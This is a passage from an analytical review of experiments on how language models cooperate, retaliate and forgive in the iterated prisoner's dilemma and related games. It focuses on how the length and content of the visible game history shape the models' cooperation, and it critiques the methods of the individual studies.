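The prompt showed both players' earlier moves. Payne and Alloui-Cros say in one place that this history was complete and in another that it was limited to 20 moves. If "move" means a round, the limit affected few matches, because even with a 10% chance of ending after each round, only about one match in nine would reach round 22.

The table below shows how often OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, all small models of their generation, cooperated after each result of the previous round. In the "added random player" tournament, the experimenters put a random player back into the population in every phase. In the last tournament, the three models faced only each other, a random player and a "Bayesian" player that tried to infer its opponent's strategy.

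| Tournament and model | Both cooperated | Only the partner defected | Only the model defected | Both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10% chance of ending** | | | | |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.2% | 15.5% | 33.3% | 8.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.2% | 3.4% | 20.2% | 8.3% |
| **25% chance of ending** | | | | |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.5% | 18.5% | 55.9% | 16.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98.1% | 1.7% | 12.8% | 12.2% |
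| **75% chance of ending** | | | | |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 16.7% | no cases | no cases |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **10%, added random player** | | | | |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.3% | 23.4% | 45.1% | 11.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.1% | 11.0% | 18.8% | 6.5% |
| **10%, mostly language models** | | | | |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.6% | 47.3% | 32.3% | 16.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.2% | 9.1% | 15.9% | 15.1% |
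| Claude 3 Haiku | 98.7% | 62.6% | 64.7% | 39.7% |

A language model with a long record in view need not behave like grim trigger. Claude 3 Haiku cooperated after nearly two thirds of its partner's lone defections and after 40% of rounds of mutual defection. This may be too forgiving. At those rates, the model would cooperate about half the time in a very long match against an opponent that always defected. The opponent would earn about 3.06 points a round, slightly more than the 3 points from steady mutual cooperation.

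Gemini behaved much more like GPT-4 had earlier, rarely cooperating after any defection. Its constant defection in the 75% tournament is weaker evidence that it is unforgiving, because the chance of another round was only 25%, and cooperating with a grim trigger player is worthwhile only if that chance is at least one half. GPT-4o mini cooperated in 95.7% of its moves under the same conditions. Its 16.7% rate after a lone defection is based on about six cases.

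These differences are not visible in the overall cooperation rates. In the tournament with mostly language models, GPT-4o mini cooperated in 95.7% of its moves and Claude 3 Haiku in 95.8%, but Claude was twice as likely as GPT-4o mini to resume cooperating after defecting alone, and more than twice as likely after both players had defected.

GPT-4o mini's rates also changed with its opponents. When each round had a 10% chance of being the last, it cooperated after 15.5% of its partner's lone defections if most opponents were fixed strategies, but after 47.3% if most were language models. A player that considers only the last round would have the same rate against both groups, apart from chance, so the difference suggests that earlier rounds also influenced GPT-4o mini. Those rounds could show whether a defection was unusual for that partner.

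The explanations that the models wrote before their moves suggest the same. An OpenAI model counted three cooperative moves and one defection by its opponent and chose to cooperate, while a Gemini model cited eight consecutive rounds of mutual defection as a reason to defect again. Older rounds can therefore count for or against forgiveness, depending on what happened in them. The explanations are sometimes wrong. An OpenAI model once cooperated after stating that both players had always cooperated, although its opponent had defected in the previous round. That move would count as forgiveness even though the model had misread the record. Payne and Alloui-Cros describe such errors as rare.

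They also found that OpenAI's models retaliated after 76.2% of defections when their explanations included reasoning about the opponent's likely strategy, and never when they did not. Gemini retaliated after 96.6% of defections with such reasoning and 84.9% without it. This doesn't prove that the reasoning caused the retaliation, because frequent defection gives a model more reason both to analyse its opponent's strategy and to retaliate.

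### Tests in 2026

Recent papers still rely on the early results. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) cites Akata and colleagues, Guo, and Fontana and colleagues for the claim that language models struggle to restore trust after a betrayal. That claim may not hold for all models, given Claude 3 Haiku's record. Newer experiments have mostly measured other things.

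*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) covers 25 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models played against each other and against fixed strategies in ten-round games with the full history in view. Anthropic's models cooperated in 69% to 72% of their moves and Google's in 8% to 57%, but these overall rates don't measure forgiveness. The prompt again included the ten-round limit, and the paper describes some models as cooperating to the end and others as exploiting the known end.

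*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) tests GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 against tit for tat, a random player, a constant cooperator and a constant defector. None of these opponents is designed to defect once and then cooperate. The program records a defection whenever it can't parse a model's answer after one retry, so in a game between two models, the partner could retaliate against a formatting error.

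*CoopEval* (2026) measures forgiveness more directly by counting how often each model cooperates after its partner cooperates and how often it does so after its partner defects. However, the first rate combines rounds in which the model has just retaliated against a partner that is now cooperating with rounds that follow uninterrupted cooperation. Since the second situation is usually far more common, a model could refuse every attempt at reconciliation and still have a high rate. *From Apology to Action* (2026) gives models another way to repair the relationship by letting them apologise after seeing the result of a game. It examines whether Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Mistral Large 3 cooperate after apologising, and how their opponents respond.

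*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, October 2026) compared human play with that of five smaller open models in much longer games, of 100 rounds each. The prompt listed every earlier round, most recent first. With a fixed partner, Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated in every round and earned 300 points, the total for 100 rounds of mutual cooperation, so its partner never defected and Qwen had nothing to forgive. Phi Mini cooperated in only 28% of rounds, but Gao and Raffo leave to future work how the models respond to a partner's defection.

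In other games, they told the model that its opponent would change from round to round, gave it no history with any particular opponent and paired it with a model that had no memory. These games changed the partner as well as the record, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the history window. Akata and colleagues, Guo, and Payne and Alloui-Cros did not vary the window. Comparing GPT-4's nine visible rounds with the 20 or more in the later tournaments would not isolate the window's effect either, because the models, payoffs, opponents and endings also differed.

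## Llama 2 against a constant defector, with ten or a hundred rounds in view

Fontana and colleagues varied how many past rounds the models could see, in a study published as a preprint in June 2024 and in conference proceedings in June 2025. They tested two open models from Meta, Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. All three are now obsolete. Hugging Face, which hosted Llama 2 for the experiments, stopped offering it through its standard service in May 2024.

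### Checking that the models could read the record

Fontana and colleagues ran each model at a temperature of 0.7, repeated every 100-round game 100 times, and averaged the results. They instructed the model to get as many points as possible in the long run. They also had it give its move before its reason, so it had no written reasoning to draw on when it chose.

An odd series of moves could come from a strategy or from a misread prompt. To check for misreading, the researchers asked the models eight kinds of questions at every round of three games against a random opponent. Some were about the rules, such as the lowest payoff in a single round. Others were about the order of play, such as what player A did in round 5, or running totals, such as player B's points so far.

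Most accuracy scores were between 80% and 100%. The researchers had rewritten the prompt several times to improve Llama 2's answers, and the final version worked for the other two models without further changes. Telling Llama 2 to think step by step did not help.

The test shows that the models could usually find a fact in the prompt when asked for it, but not that they used it when choosing a move. The scores are also averages over whole games, so a decline in late rounds, when the record is longest, could go unnoticed.

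### Ten rounds or the whole game

To choose a window for their main experiment, Fontana and colleagues had the models play an opponent that always defects. They reasoned that once a model has recognised such an opponent, it should defect too.

| Model | Ten rounds in view | Full history in view |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Defects steadily after 5 to 10 rounds | Defects after 5 to 10 rounds, then drifts back and cooperates fully after about round 50 |
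| Llama 3 | Keeps defecting | Keeps defecting |
| GPT-3.5 | Slowly falls to about 20% cooperation | Slowly falls to about 20% cooperation |

Llama 2's early moves were bound to be similar in the two conditions, because the two records are the same through round 11.

Llama 2 lost points by returning to cooperation. Against a constant defector, a player gets 1 point per round for defecting and 0 for cooperating. If Llama 2 cooperated throughout the last 50 rounds, it would give up 50 points and raise its opponent's score for those rounds from 50 to 250.

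The researchers also tried other windows with Llama 2 and measured its average cooperation over roughly the last ten rounds, after its behaviour had settled. They graph the results for windows of up to about 40 rounds, but in the text they report only that windows of around ten rounds produced the expected defection. The graph's vertical scale has no label above 60%, which suggests that none of these windows led to the full cooperation seen with the complete history.

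The paper does not discuss very short windows. At the start of a game, Llama 2 took five to ten rounds to settle into defection. If it had to see that many defections at once, a window of two or three rounds would be too short, and Llama 2 would keep cooperating at least some of the time. Cooperation would then be lowest at a medium-length window and higher at shorter and longer ones.

### Why a longer record might restore cooperation

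A rule based only on the share of defections in the partner's visible moves can't explain Llama 2's change. That share is 100% whether the prompt shows ten rounds or ninety. The round number and the approaching end of the game can't explain it either, because the prompts with ten rounds in view contained the same information about both.

Fontana and colleagues suggest that two causes combine. Llama 2 may have a preference for positive ideas, which would draw it towards the word "cooperate" and away from "defect", and it may have difficulty getting useful information out of long prompts. As the record grows, the model would then make less use of it and rely more on its preference. Neither cause is enough alone, because a preference for cooperation would also be present with ten rounds in view, and difficulty with long prompts doesn't explain why Llama 2 settled on cooperation instead of a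 mixture of moves.

The prompt format makes it unlikely that Llama 2 failed to find the opponent's record. In round 60 of a game with the full history in view, the prompt would list the opponent's totals as 0 cooperations and 59 defections. Llama 2 answered questions about such totals almost perfectly when the prompt included them. It may have been able to report the opponent's record but failed to act on it.

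Llama 2's own earlier moves may also have influenced its choices. With ten rounds in view, its early cooperation would disappear from the visible history by about round 20, leaving only mutual defection, which the model might continue. With the full history, the early cooperation stays in view. Even then, most of Llama 2's moves were defections by the time it began to cooperate again, so imitation of its own record seems unlikely to fully explain the difference.

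Two further experiments could help separate the suggested causes:

- **Neutral names.** If Llama 2 stopped drifting towards cooperation when the options had names like the F and J that Akata and colleagues used, the wording would be at least partly responsible.
- **Padding.** A prompt could show only the last ten rounds but include enough irrelevant text to make it as long as the full history. If cooperation returned, the length of the prompt would be responsible. If Llama 2 kept defecting, the cause would more likely be something in the older rounds.

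Fontana and colleagues ran neither experiment, so their explanation is a plausible guess. Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 also did not show the weakness it addresses in the same test. Liu and colleagues found the opposite trend in self-play, where some newer models cooperated less as the window grew.

### Why this isn't useful forgiveness

Under the strict definition, Llama 2 forgave every defection late in the game when it saw the full history, and none when it saw only ten rounds. Forgiveness is useful when it gives both players a way back to mutual cooperation, but this opponent would defect whatever Llama 2 did, so the result does not show that a longer memory made the model better at forgiving.

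A player that doesn't know its opponent's rule could still have a good reason to try cooperating. Suppose it cooperates once in round 51 and loses 1 point by doing so. If the opponent copies its last move, the two can cooperate for the remaining 49 rounds, and the player earns 98 points more in those rounds than it would from mutual defection. The attempt is worthwhile if the chance of such an opponent is more than about 1%. Fontana and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the case when they call defection the only logical strategy once the opponent's pattern is clear.

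That argument supports only an occasional attempt, however, and Llama 2 kept cooperating for dozens of rounds while its opponent kept defecting. With the full history in view, the prompt also included the early rounds, in which cooperating had not worked either. GPT-3.5's 20% cooperation is harder to interpret, because it could reflect repeated attempts at reconciliation or just noise.

### Opponents that cooperate at random

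Fontana and colleagues chose a window of ten rounds for the rest of the study. The opponents now cooperated at random with a fixed probability, which ranged from 0% to 100% across games.

Llama 2 hardly ever cooperated with opponents that cooperated 40% of the time or less. Above that level, its own cooperation rate rose in an S-shaped curve, most steeply when the opponent cooperated 60% to 70% of the time. Llama 3 cooperated in less than 30% of rounds with every opponent that ever defected, but in nearly 100% with one that always cooperated. GPT-3.5 cooperated in 20% to 40% of rounds when the opponent cooperated less than half the time. Its rate rose more gradually and stayed below 100% even with an opponent that always cooperated.

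None of these opponents responded to the model's moves, so a player with this information would always defect. If the opponent cooperates with probability a, defecting earns an average of 1 + 4a points a round and cooperating earns 3a. The difference, 1 + a, grows as the opponent cooperates more often. Compared with defecting, cooperating loses 1 point a round against a constant defector and 2 points against a constant cooperator. The models had no information that their opponents chose at random, and constant defection could have lost them many more points against a partner that retaliates.

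The next table gives calculated cooperation rates for three fixed rules against the same kind of opponent, once ten rounds are in view. The share rule defects if more than 30% of the opponent's visible moves are defections, and windowed grim trigger defects if any of those moves is a defection.

| Opponent cooperates | Tit for tat | Share rule, ten rounds in view | Windowed grim trigger, ten rounds in view |
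|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 40% | 40% | 5% | 0% |
| 50% | 50% | 17% | 0% |
| 60% | 60% | 38% | 1% |
| 70% | 70% | 65% | 3% |
| 80% | 80% | 88% | 11% |
| 90% | 90% | 99% | 35% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The share rule gives a curve much like Llama 2's, with very little cooperation until the opponent cooperates more than 40% of the time and the steepest rise between 60% and 70%. Llama 3's results look more like windowed grim trigger, though slightly stricter. Against an opponent that cooperates 90% of the time, windowed grim trigger would cooperate in about 38% of all 100 rounds, including the first ten, while Llama 3 stayed below 30%. Grim trigger with the full history would cooperate in only about 10%, as would the version that Pal and colleagues use, in which a player that sees its own last defection defects again.

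Temperature had little effect on the pattern. The researchers retested Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 at temperatures of 0.1 and 1.0, with ten games per opponent, and found correlations of at least 0.97 between the results at different temperatures. But GPT-3.5's curve became more S-shaped at lower temperatures, so random variation in its answers may explain part of its gradual rise. Llama 2 was no longer available on the standard service for this check.

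### Matching the moves to known strategies

Fontana and colleagues also compared the order of each model's moves with eight known strategies. They used the strategy frequency estimation method, which Romero and Rosokha had applied to human players in 2018. In simplified form, it works like this:

1. Take the opponent's moves from a game and work out what each strategy would have played against them.
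2. Assume that a player following a strategy occasionally makes a mistake, and calculate how probable the model's actual moves would be under each strategy.
3. Find the combination of strategies that makes the observed moves most probable, and score each strategy from 0 to 1.

To illustrate the second step, suppose the invented player from the first section makes a mistake in 10% of rounds. A strategy that matches m of the player's ten moves gives the sequence a probability of 0.9^m × 0.1^(10 − m). Each additional match makes the sequence nine times as probable.

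| Strategy | Moves matched out of ten | Probability compared with tit for tat |
|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 8 | 1 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 7 | 1/9 |
| Always cooperate | 7 | 1/9 |
| Grim trigger | 6 | 1/81 |
| Always defect | 3 | 1/59,049 |

Tit for tat is the best match here, even though the invented player doesn't follow it, because the method can only return a strategy on its list.

Fontana and colleagues averaged the scores over all games with each opponent. Llama 3 was closest to grim trigger at every level of opponent cooperation for which they report scores. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were also closest to grim trigger when the opponent defected often, but closest to always cooperate when it cooperated more than about 60% of the time. Elsewhere, the researchers say that Llama 2 switched abruptly at about 70%, whereas GPT-3.5 changed gradually, starting at about 20%. No other strategy contributed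 significantly.

These labels are approximate. Against the constant defector, grim trigger would cooperate only in round 1, but Llama 2 took five to ten rounds to settle into defection and GPT-3.5 never stopped cooperating completely. Grim trigger is also hard to tell from always defect when the opponent defects often. Against an opponent that cooperates 30% of the time, grim trigger cooperates for an average of 1.4 rounds, so the two strategies differ in one or two moves out of a hundred.

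A player following the share rule in the earlier table would look like grim trigger against hostile opponents and like always cooperate against friendly ones, so the change from one to the other does not mean that Llama 2 switched strategies. The eight strategies included neither the share rule nor any version of grim trigger with a limited window. Llama 3 saw only ten rounds, so it could keep punishing an older defection only by responding to later moves that were still in the record.

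### Never nice, forgiving and retaliatory at once

The researchers also scored all three models on five behavioural measures. Against mostly hostile opponents, the models usually retaliated, rarely forgave and often defected without immediate provocation, although GPT-3.5 was more moderate than the others. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 became more forgiving when the opponent cooperated more than half the time. Llama 3 rarely forgave any opponent that defected at all.

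All three models scored well on being nice, meaning that they were seldom the first to defect. To avoid defecting first, a model has to cooperate only in round 1 if the opponent defects then, but in all 100 rounds if the opponent never defects. The models cooperated in all 100 rounds in half of their games.

Fontana and colleagues found that no model was nice, forgiving and retaliatory at once against any opponent. They describe strategies that combine all three traits, such as tit for tat, as the most successful against a wide range of opponents. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 became less retaliatory as they became more forgiving, which one would expect if their choices depended mostly on how often the opponent had defected and little on when.

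*Nicer Than Humans* takes its title from the finding that Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people do. But the researchers took the human results from earlier experiments, in which people played against others who could respond to them, so some of the difference could come from the opponents.

### How the choice of window affected the results

Fontana and colleagues chose the ten-round window because it produced near-zero cooperation from Llama 2 against the constant defector, so the same result in the main experiment was not an independent finding. With the full history in view, Llama 2 would have cooperated with this opponent in at least about half of all rounds, and the left end of its curve would have been much higher. Its apparent switch from grim trigger to always cooperate might then have been weaker or absent.

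The window could also have changed the shape of the curve even for a model that used the record perfectly. Against an opponent that cooperates half the time, a model following the share rule would cooperate in 50% of rounds with one round in view, 17% with ten and about 1% with 40. Llama 2's caution towards such opponents may therefore come partly from the window and partly from the model.

The choice seems safer for Llama 3 and GPT-3.5, which played about the same against the constant defector with ten rounds visible as with the full history. But a constant defector is a poor test of whether older rounds matter, because its older moves are the same as its recent ones. Grim trigger, for example, would defect from round 2 onward with either a ten-round window or the full history, even though the window greatly changes how it treats an opponent that defects only occasionally.

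A test against such mixed opponents would have been more informative. Fontana and colleagues mention in the first version of their paper, which covered only Llama 2, that they also used a random player and a constant cooperator to choose the window, but they report results only for the constant defector.

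## Changing what the record says and who can see it

In their main experiment, a sweep across the nine window sizes from 0 to 80 rounds, Liu and colleagues had each of seven models play copies of itself in the prisoner's dilemma and three related games. Several models cooperated less in some of these games as the window grew, a fall that Liu and colleagues call the memory curse. A longer history window both lengthens the prompt and shows the model more of what its partner did, and either change could have caused the fall. To separate the two, the researchers kept the record at 80 rounds and rewrote most of it.

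### Invented cooperation in an 80-round record

This test used the Trust Game, where players earn 10 points each for mutual cooperation and 4 each for mutual defection, and a lone defector can earn 20. In the prisoner's dilemma, three of the five models tested here already cooperated almost always, so there was little lost cooperation to restore.

Before each move, the program built a record of 80 rounds. The most recent X rounds were real, and the other 80 − X showed both players cooperating and earning 10 points each, whatever had happened. With X = 2, if two players were stuck in mutual defection, the record would show 78 rounds of cooperation followed by two of defection. Each model played a copy of itself for 500 rounds, three times for each value of X.

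The table gives the cooperation rates. The last column, taken from the original sweep, shows the rates when the models saw two real rounds and nothing else.

| Model | X = 2 | X = 10 | X = 40 | X = 80 (all real) | Plain two-round window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 97.4% | 65.8% | 31.6% | 6.9% | 50.8% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 87.9% | 70.8% | 11.6% | 2.2% | 45.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.0% | 46.0% | 10.6% | 9.5% | 51.2% |
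| Mistral-7B | 45.4% | 32.7% | 28.5% | 34.8% | 37.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 36.3% | 26.4% | 13.5% | 3.4% | 28.7% |

The record was equally long for every value of X, so prompt length alone can't explain why cooperation collapsed. A longer record could still reduce cooperation further when its content is bad. Checking that would take a test like the padding test suggested for Llama 2.

Mistral-7B doesn't fit the pattern well. Replacing half of its real record with invented cooperation lowered its cooperation rate from 34.8% to 28.5%. The model may cooperate less with a partner that seems to have started defecting after a long period of cooperation than with one that was always unreliable, but the test doesn't show that.

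Some results also vary widely between runs. Llama-3.3-70B averaged 31.6% at X = 40 over three games, with a standard deviation of 35 points.

### Why a false record is weak evidence of a mistake

Liu and colleagues conclude that the models are vulnerable to accumulated negative content. But their rewriting both hid defections and gave each model false evidence that its partner was trustworthy. It is reasonable to cooperate more with a partner who appears to have cooperated 78 times, so the increase in cooperation doesn't show that the model was wrong to defect when it saw the real record.

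A player following the share rule, with the earlier threshold of 20%, retaliates for a single defection in a plain two-round window. In a rewritten record with X = 2, it cooperates even after two defections, because they make up only 2.5% of the record. Up to X = 16, the partner can't push the share above 20% even by defecting every round, whereas at X = 40 it can do so with 17 defections. This player would cooperate less as X grew, as most of the models did, even though its rule for responding to defection stayed the same.

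With X at 16 or below, the same player would also keep cooperating forever with a constant defector. The models in the experiment did not face this risk, because each played against a copy of itself whose record the program had rewritten in the same way. The partner's actual moves came to largely match the false evidence. At X = 2, Llama-3.3-70B's partner cooperated about 97% of the time.

That leaves little to learn about forgiveness, because a partner that cooperates 97% of the time rarely defects. Llama-3.3-70B may have forgiven those defections quickly, or the invented rounds may have prevented most defections. We can't tell which from the overall cooperation rate.

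### Forgetting compared with inventing

Shortening the visible history accounts for only part of the recovery in cooperation. Showing Llama-3.3-70B two real rounds instead of 80 raised its cooperation rate by 44 points, from 6.9% to 50.8%, and adding 78 invented rounds raised it by another 47. For Gemma-3-12B, the shorter history added 42 points and the invented rounds another 33.

Llama-4-Scout-17B cooperated 21.3% of the time when the visible history contained only ten real rounds, and 70.8% when 70 invented rounds came before them. Mistral-7B again changed in the opposite direction, falling from 39.3% to 32.7%.

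Windowed grim trigger could not produce these differences, because the invented rounds contain no defections. The models that cooperated more must have responded to the old cooperation or to something else that changed with it.

One prompt was also much longer, and each stated a different number of visible rounds. Small changes like these can greatly affect cooperation. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) described the same strategic, payoff-maximising persona in a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table for a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. Changing the format shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by as much as 76 percentage points, while the same change shifted another model's rate by 1 point.

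The two-round window is also only one possible comparison. When the models could see only one round, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in every round of the Trust Game without any invented history, while Gemma-3-12B cooperated in 0.1% of its moves.

### Mixing defections into the invented rounds

Liu and colleagues repeated the test in the Traveler's Dilemma, in which each player claims between 2 and 5 points and the player with the lower claim gains a bonus that the other player loses. They count only a claim of 5 as cooperation. One version of the record again contained only invented cooperation. For the other, they drew the invented moves from the mix seen in actual play, then changed claims of 3 to 2 and claims of 4 to 5. The next table compares the two versions at X = 2 with the real record.

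| Model | Invented cooperation only | Invented cooperation and defection | All real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 99.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 99.0% | 94.5% | 35.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 52.4% | 28.8% | 16.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 41.8% | 3.1% | 2.7% |

Mixing in defections wiped out nearly all of the gain from the invented rounds for GPT-OSS-20B and about two thirds of it for Mistral-7B. The record was 80 rounds long in each case, so both results support the view that content matters. The effect was inconsistent. With ten real rounds, GPT-OSS-20B averaged 29.5% on the mixed record, close to its 34.4% on the cooperative one, and its runs varied widely.

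The results for the two Llama models are less informative. Both models already made the highest claim almost every time, so if the researchers drew the mix from each model's own games, the "mixed" record would have contained hardly any defections. Gemma-3-12B's high rate may have a similar explanation, because turning claims of 4 into claims of 5 could have made its mixed record look more cooperative than the real one.

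### What one older round can change

Pal and colleagues varied the content of a much shorter record in the prisoner's dilemma itself. They told each of five models what both players had supposedly done in the last round and asked for the next move, with no explanation. They repeated the question 50 times for each possible outcome of that round. Because they chose the outcomes, a model's own earlier play could not affect what it saw.

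When only the partner had defected in the single visible round, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o defected every time, while Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in 13 of 50 trials. The models differed more when only the model itself had defected. Claude cooperated in all 50 trials, Llama in 49, GPT-5 in 27, Gemini in one and GPT-4o in none. With only one round visible, the models couldn't tell whether their own defection had been retaliation.

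A model that sees two rounds instead of one can see what led to a defection, and this changed some of the models' choices. Claude always cooperated after mutual cooperation when it saw only that round, but it defected when it also saw that the partner had exploited it in the round before. Other outcomes in that earlier round did not make it less forgiving. GPT-5 became more forgiving in a different situation. It was willing to cooperate after its partner exploited it if it had exploited the partner one round earlier, which would make the partner's defection look like retaliation.

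These comparisons all show the model two rounds, so the difference must come from the content of the older round. However, Claude's change in behavior might rarely matter in practice. Claude always defected immediately after being exploited, so in its own games mutual cooperation would not directly follow exploitation unless it made a mistake.

### A short window against a long one

When both players' windows grow together, a model may cooperate less because it sees more of the past or because its partner has become less cooperative. Liu and colleagues therefore used the Trust Game again to pair two copies of the same model, one that saw two rounds and one that saw 80.

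| Model | Player seeing 2 rounds | Player seeing 80 rounds | Gap in points | Both see 2 | Both see 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 32.3% | 4.2% | 28 | 45.2% | 2.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 38.0% | 17.7% | 20 | 51.2% | 9.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 32.2% | 12.9% | 19 | 52.1% | 6.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 22.3% | 5.3% | 17 | 28.7% | 3.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 40.7% | 30.5% | 10 | 37.8% | 34.8% |

In every pair, the player with the long window cooperated less than its partner. If both players mostly returned what they received, having the more cooperative partner would have pushed the long-window player toward cooperating more. The result is therefore stronger evidence of a window effect than the games in which both players had the same window.

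The gaps also rule out tit for tat. If either player in a pair had followed it, their totals of cooperative moves would have differed by at most one over the whole game. In the Llama-4-Scout-17B pairs, the player with the short window must have cooperated while its partner defected in at least 28% of rounds, which is at least 87% of the rounds in which it cooperated.

Liu and colleagues call the players with short windows "forgivers" and those with long windows "grudge-holders", but the cooperation rates don't show whether those names are accurate. As with GPT-4, the long-window player might have been exploiting a cooperative partner instead of holding a grudge. The short-window player might have been forgiving, or slow to learn that cooperation wasn't benefiting it.

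In the Trust Game, Player 1 also had the short window every time, and Liu and colleagues describe the payoffs as depending on a player's role. A difference between the players could therefore come from their roles or their windows. The rates for pairs with equal windows combine both players, so they don't show how much the players would differ because of their roles alone. Swapping the players' windows would have separated the two effects.

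Every pair in which only one player had a long window cooperated slightly less than the midpoint between pairs with two long windows and pairs with two short ones. The shortfall ranged from 1 to 7 points. It was largest for Llama-3.3-70B, but the differences between that model's runs were about as large.

### Mixed groups of three

Liu and colleagues also mixed windows in a three-player Public Goods Game, in which contributing to a shared pool lowers the contributor's own payoff but raises the group's total. This table gives the share of moves that were contributions.

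| Model | All three see 2 rounds | Two see 2, one sees 80 | One sees 2, two see 80 | All three see 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.8% | 100% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 82.6% | 88.7% | 90.1% | 45.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 76.3% | 61.8% | 56.0% | 50.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 64.5% | 59.4% | 60.5% | 50.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.4% | 28.2% | 15.9% | 21.2% |

The researchers describe a contagion of distrust, in which even one player with a long window draws the others into defection. GPT-OSS-20B and Mistral-7B come closest to this. Gemma-3-12B dropped 5 points after one player received a long window, which is less than the variation between its runs. Llama-3.3-70B contributed almost every time in every kind of group.

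Even where contributions fell, the players with short windows accounted for little of the drop. When one GPT-OSS-20B player with a short window faced two with long windows, it contributed 37.7% of the time, compared with 47.4% for players in an all-short-window group. The other two contributed 5.0% of the time. For Mistral-7B, the lone short-window player contributed 70.6% of the time, down from 76.3%, while its partners contributed 48.8%. Liu and colleagues regard the lone player's persistence as resilience, but a player that keeps contributing when the others rarely do is also being exploited.

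The results for Llama-4-Scout-17B contradict the contagion account. Both kinds of mixed group contributed more than either uniform group. In groups where one player had a short window, even the players who saw 80 rounds contributed 89.8% of the time, about twice the rate in groups where everyone saw 80 rounds.

The share rule suggests how this could happen. In a mixed group, the long-window players could ignore small lapses, and the short-window player could be the first to resume contributing after a longer breakdown. Its contributions would improve the record the others see. Nobody has tested this explanation on Llama-4-Scout-17B.

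Chance may also have played a part. The model's 45.8% rate in groups with only long windows has a standard deviation of 24 points. Such rates can also differ a lot between experiments. When all three GPT-OSS-20B players in a group saw 80 rounds, they contributed 5.2% of the time in the original sweep and 21.2% in this experiment.

### Erasing part of the record during a game

The previous experiments kept the same kind of record throughout a game. *Strategic Amnesia in LLM Agents playing the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Monoli, Sciangula and colleagues, WOA 2026 workshop) changed the record partway through. GPT-4o mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3 Flash Preview each played 20 rounds against an opponent that always defected, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

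After 14 rounds, the researchers did one of four things:

- left the record alone, as a control;
- removed the opponent's defections;
- restricted the record to the last three rounds;
- restricted it to the last seven rounds.

The models saw the history of play before the change in half of the games and saw no history in the other half, where there was nothing to alter. The researchers also asked the models for written reflections in half of the games in each group. The full experiment produced 3,840 moves.

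| Treatment after round 14 | Cooperation before | Cooperation after | Change in points | Change with history shown | Change with no history shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alteration | 25.2% | 19.8% | −5.4 | −10.0 | −0.7 |
| Defections removed | 26.9% | 21.9% | −5.1 | −4.2 | −6.0 |
| Last three rounds only | 24.9% | 20.5% | −4.4 | −7.0 | −1.7 |
| Last seven rounds only | 25.5% | 18.4% | −7.0 | −9.2 | −4.9 |

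None of the alterations restored cooperation. Monoli and colleagues claim that erasing the evidence of defection deepened the collapse, but their control doesn't support this. Among the models that could see the history, cooperation fell most in the control games, by 5.4 points, even though nothing was altered. Differences of this size can easily arise by chance. In the games without history, cooperation fell by 6.0 points when the researchers "removed" defections that the models had never seen.

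In the games with visible history, average cooperation fell from 16.8% in the first 14 rounds to 9.2% in the last six. Most of that fall comes from including the first round in the average, when models cooperated before the opponent had done anything. Without that round, the earlier average drops to about 10.4%. Cooperation therefore fell almost at once and then changed little. In the control games with visible history, it fell from 100% in the first round to 4% in the second.

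Gemini 3 Flash Preview cooperated in 4.3% of moves before the alteration and none afterwards, which Monoli and colleagues describe as an irreversible collapse. In the games without reflections, its cooperation fell by 3.6 points, and one cooperative opening move in each game with visible history would be enough to produce that entire fall. The other models also cooperated less in the final rounds. Cooperation fell from 45.7% to 38.2% for GPT-4o mini, from 43.3% to 36.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and from 9.1% to 5.9% for o4-mini.

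The paper also reports a "forgiveness" probability of 8.3% before the alteration and 7.1% after it. This must be the chance that a model returned to cooperation after its own defection, which is not the usual measure. The researchers separate moves that followed cooperation from moves that followed defection, and because the opponent defected in every round, they must have sorted them by the model's own last move. By the strict definition, which counts any cooperation after the partner's defection, the rate before the alteration was about 22% across all games and 10% in the games with visible history.

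It is also hard for any change to the record to help when the opponent always defects. As in the tests of Llama 2, the opponent's recent moves are the same as its older ones. Removing the defections could help briefly, but the opponent defects again in the next round, and one visible defection had been enough to end nearly all cooperation at the start.

The deletions may have been incomplete as well. When models wrote reflections, these stayed in the prompt after the researchers altered the list of moves, so a reflection might still describe the opponent as a persistent defector. When the researchers removed defections, cooperation fell by 9.3 points with reflections and by 0.8 without them. Monoli and colleagues take this as evidence that a model's own reasoning kept it from recovering. However, cooperation also fell more with reflections in the control games, where the researchers altered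 nothing (7.8 points compared with 2.9).

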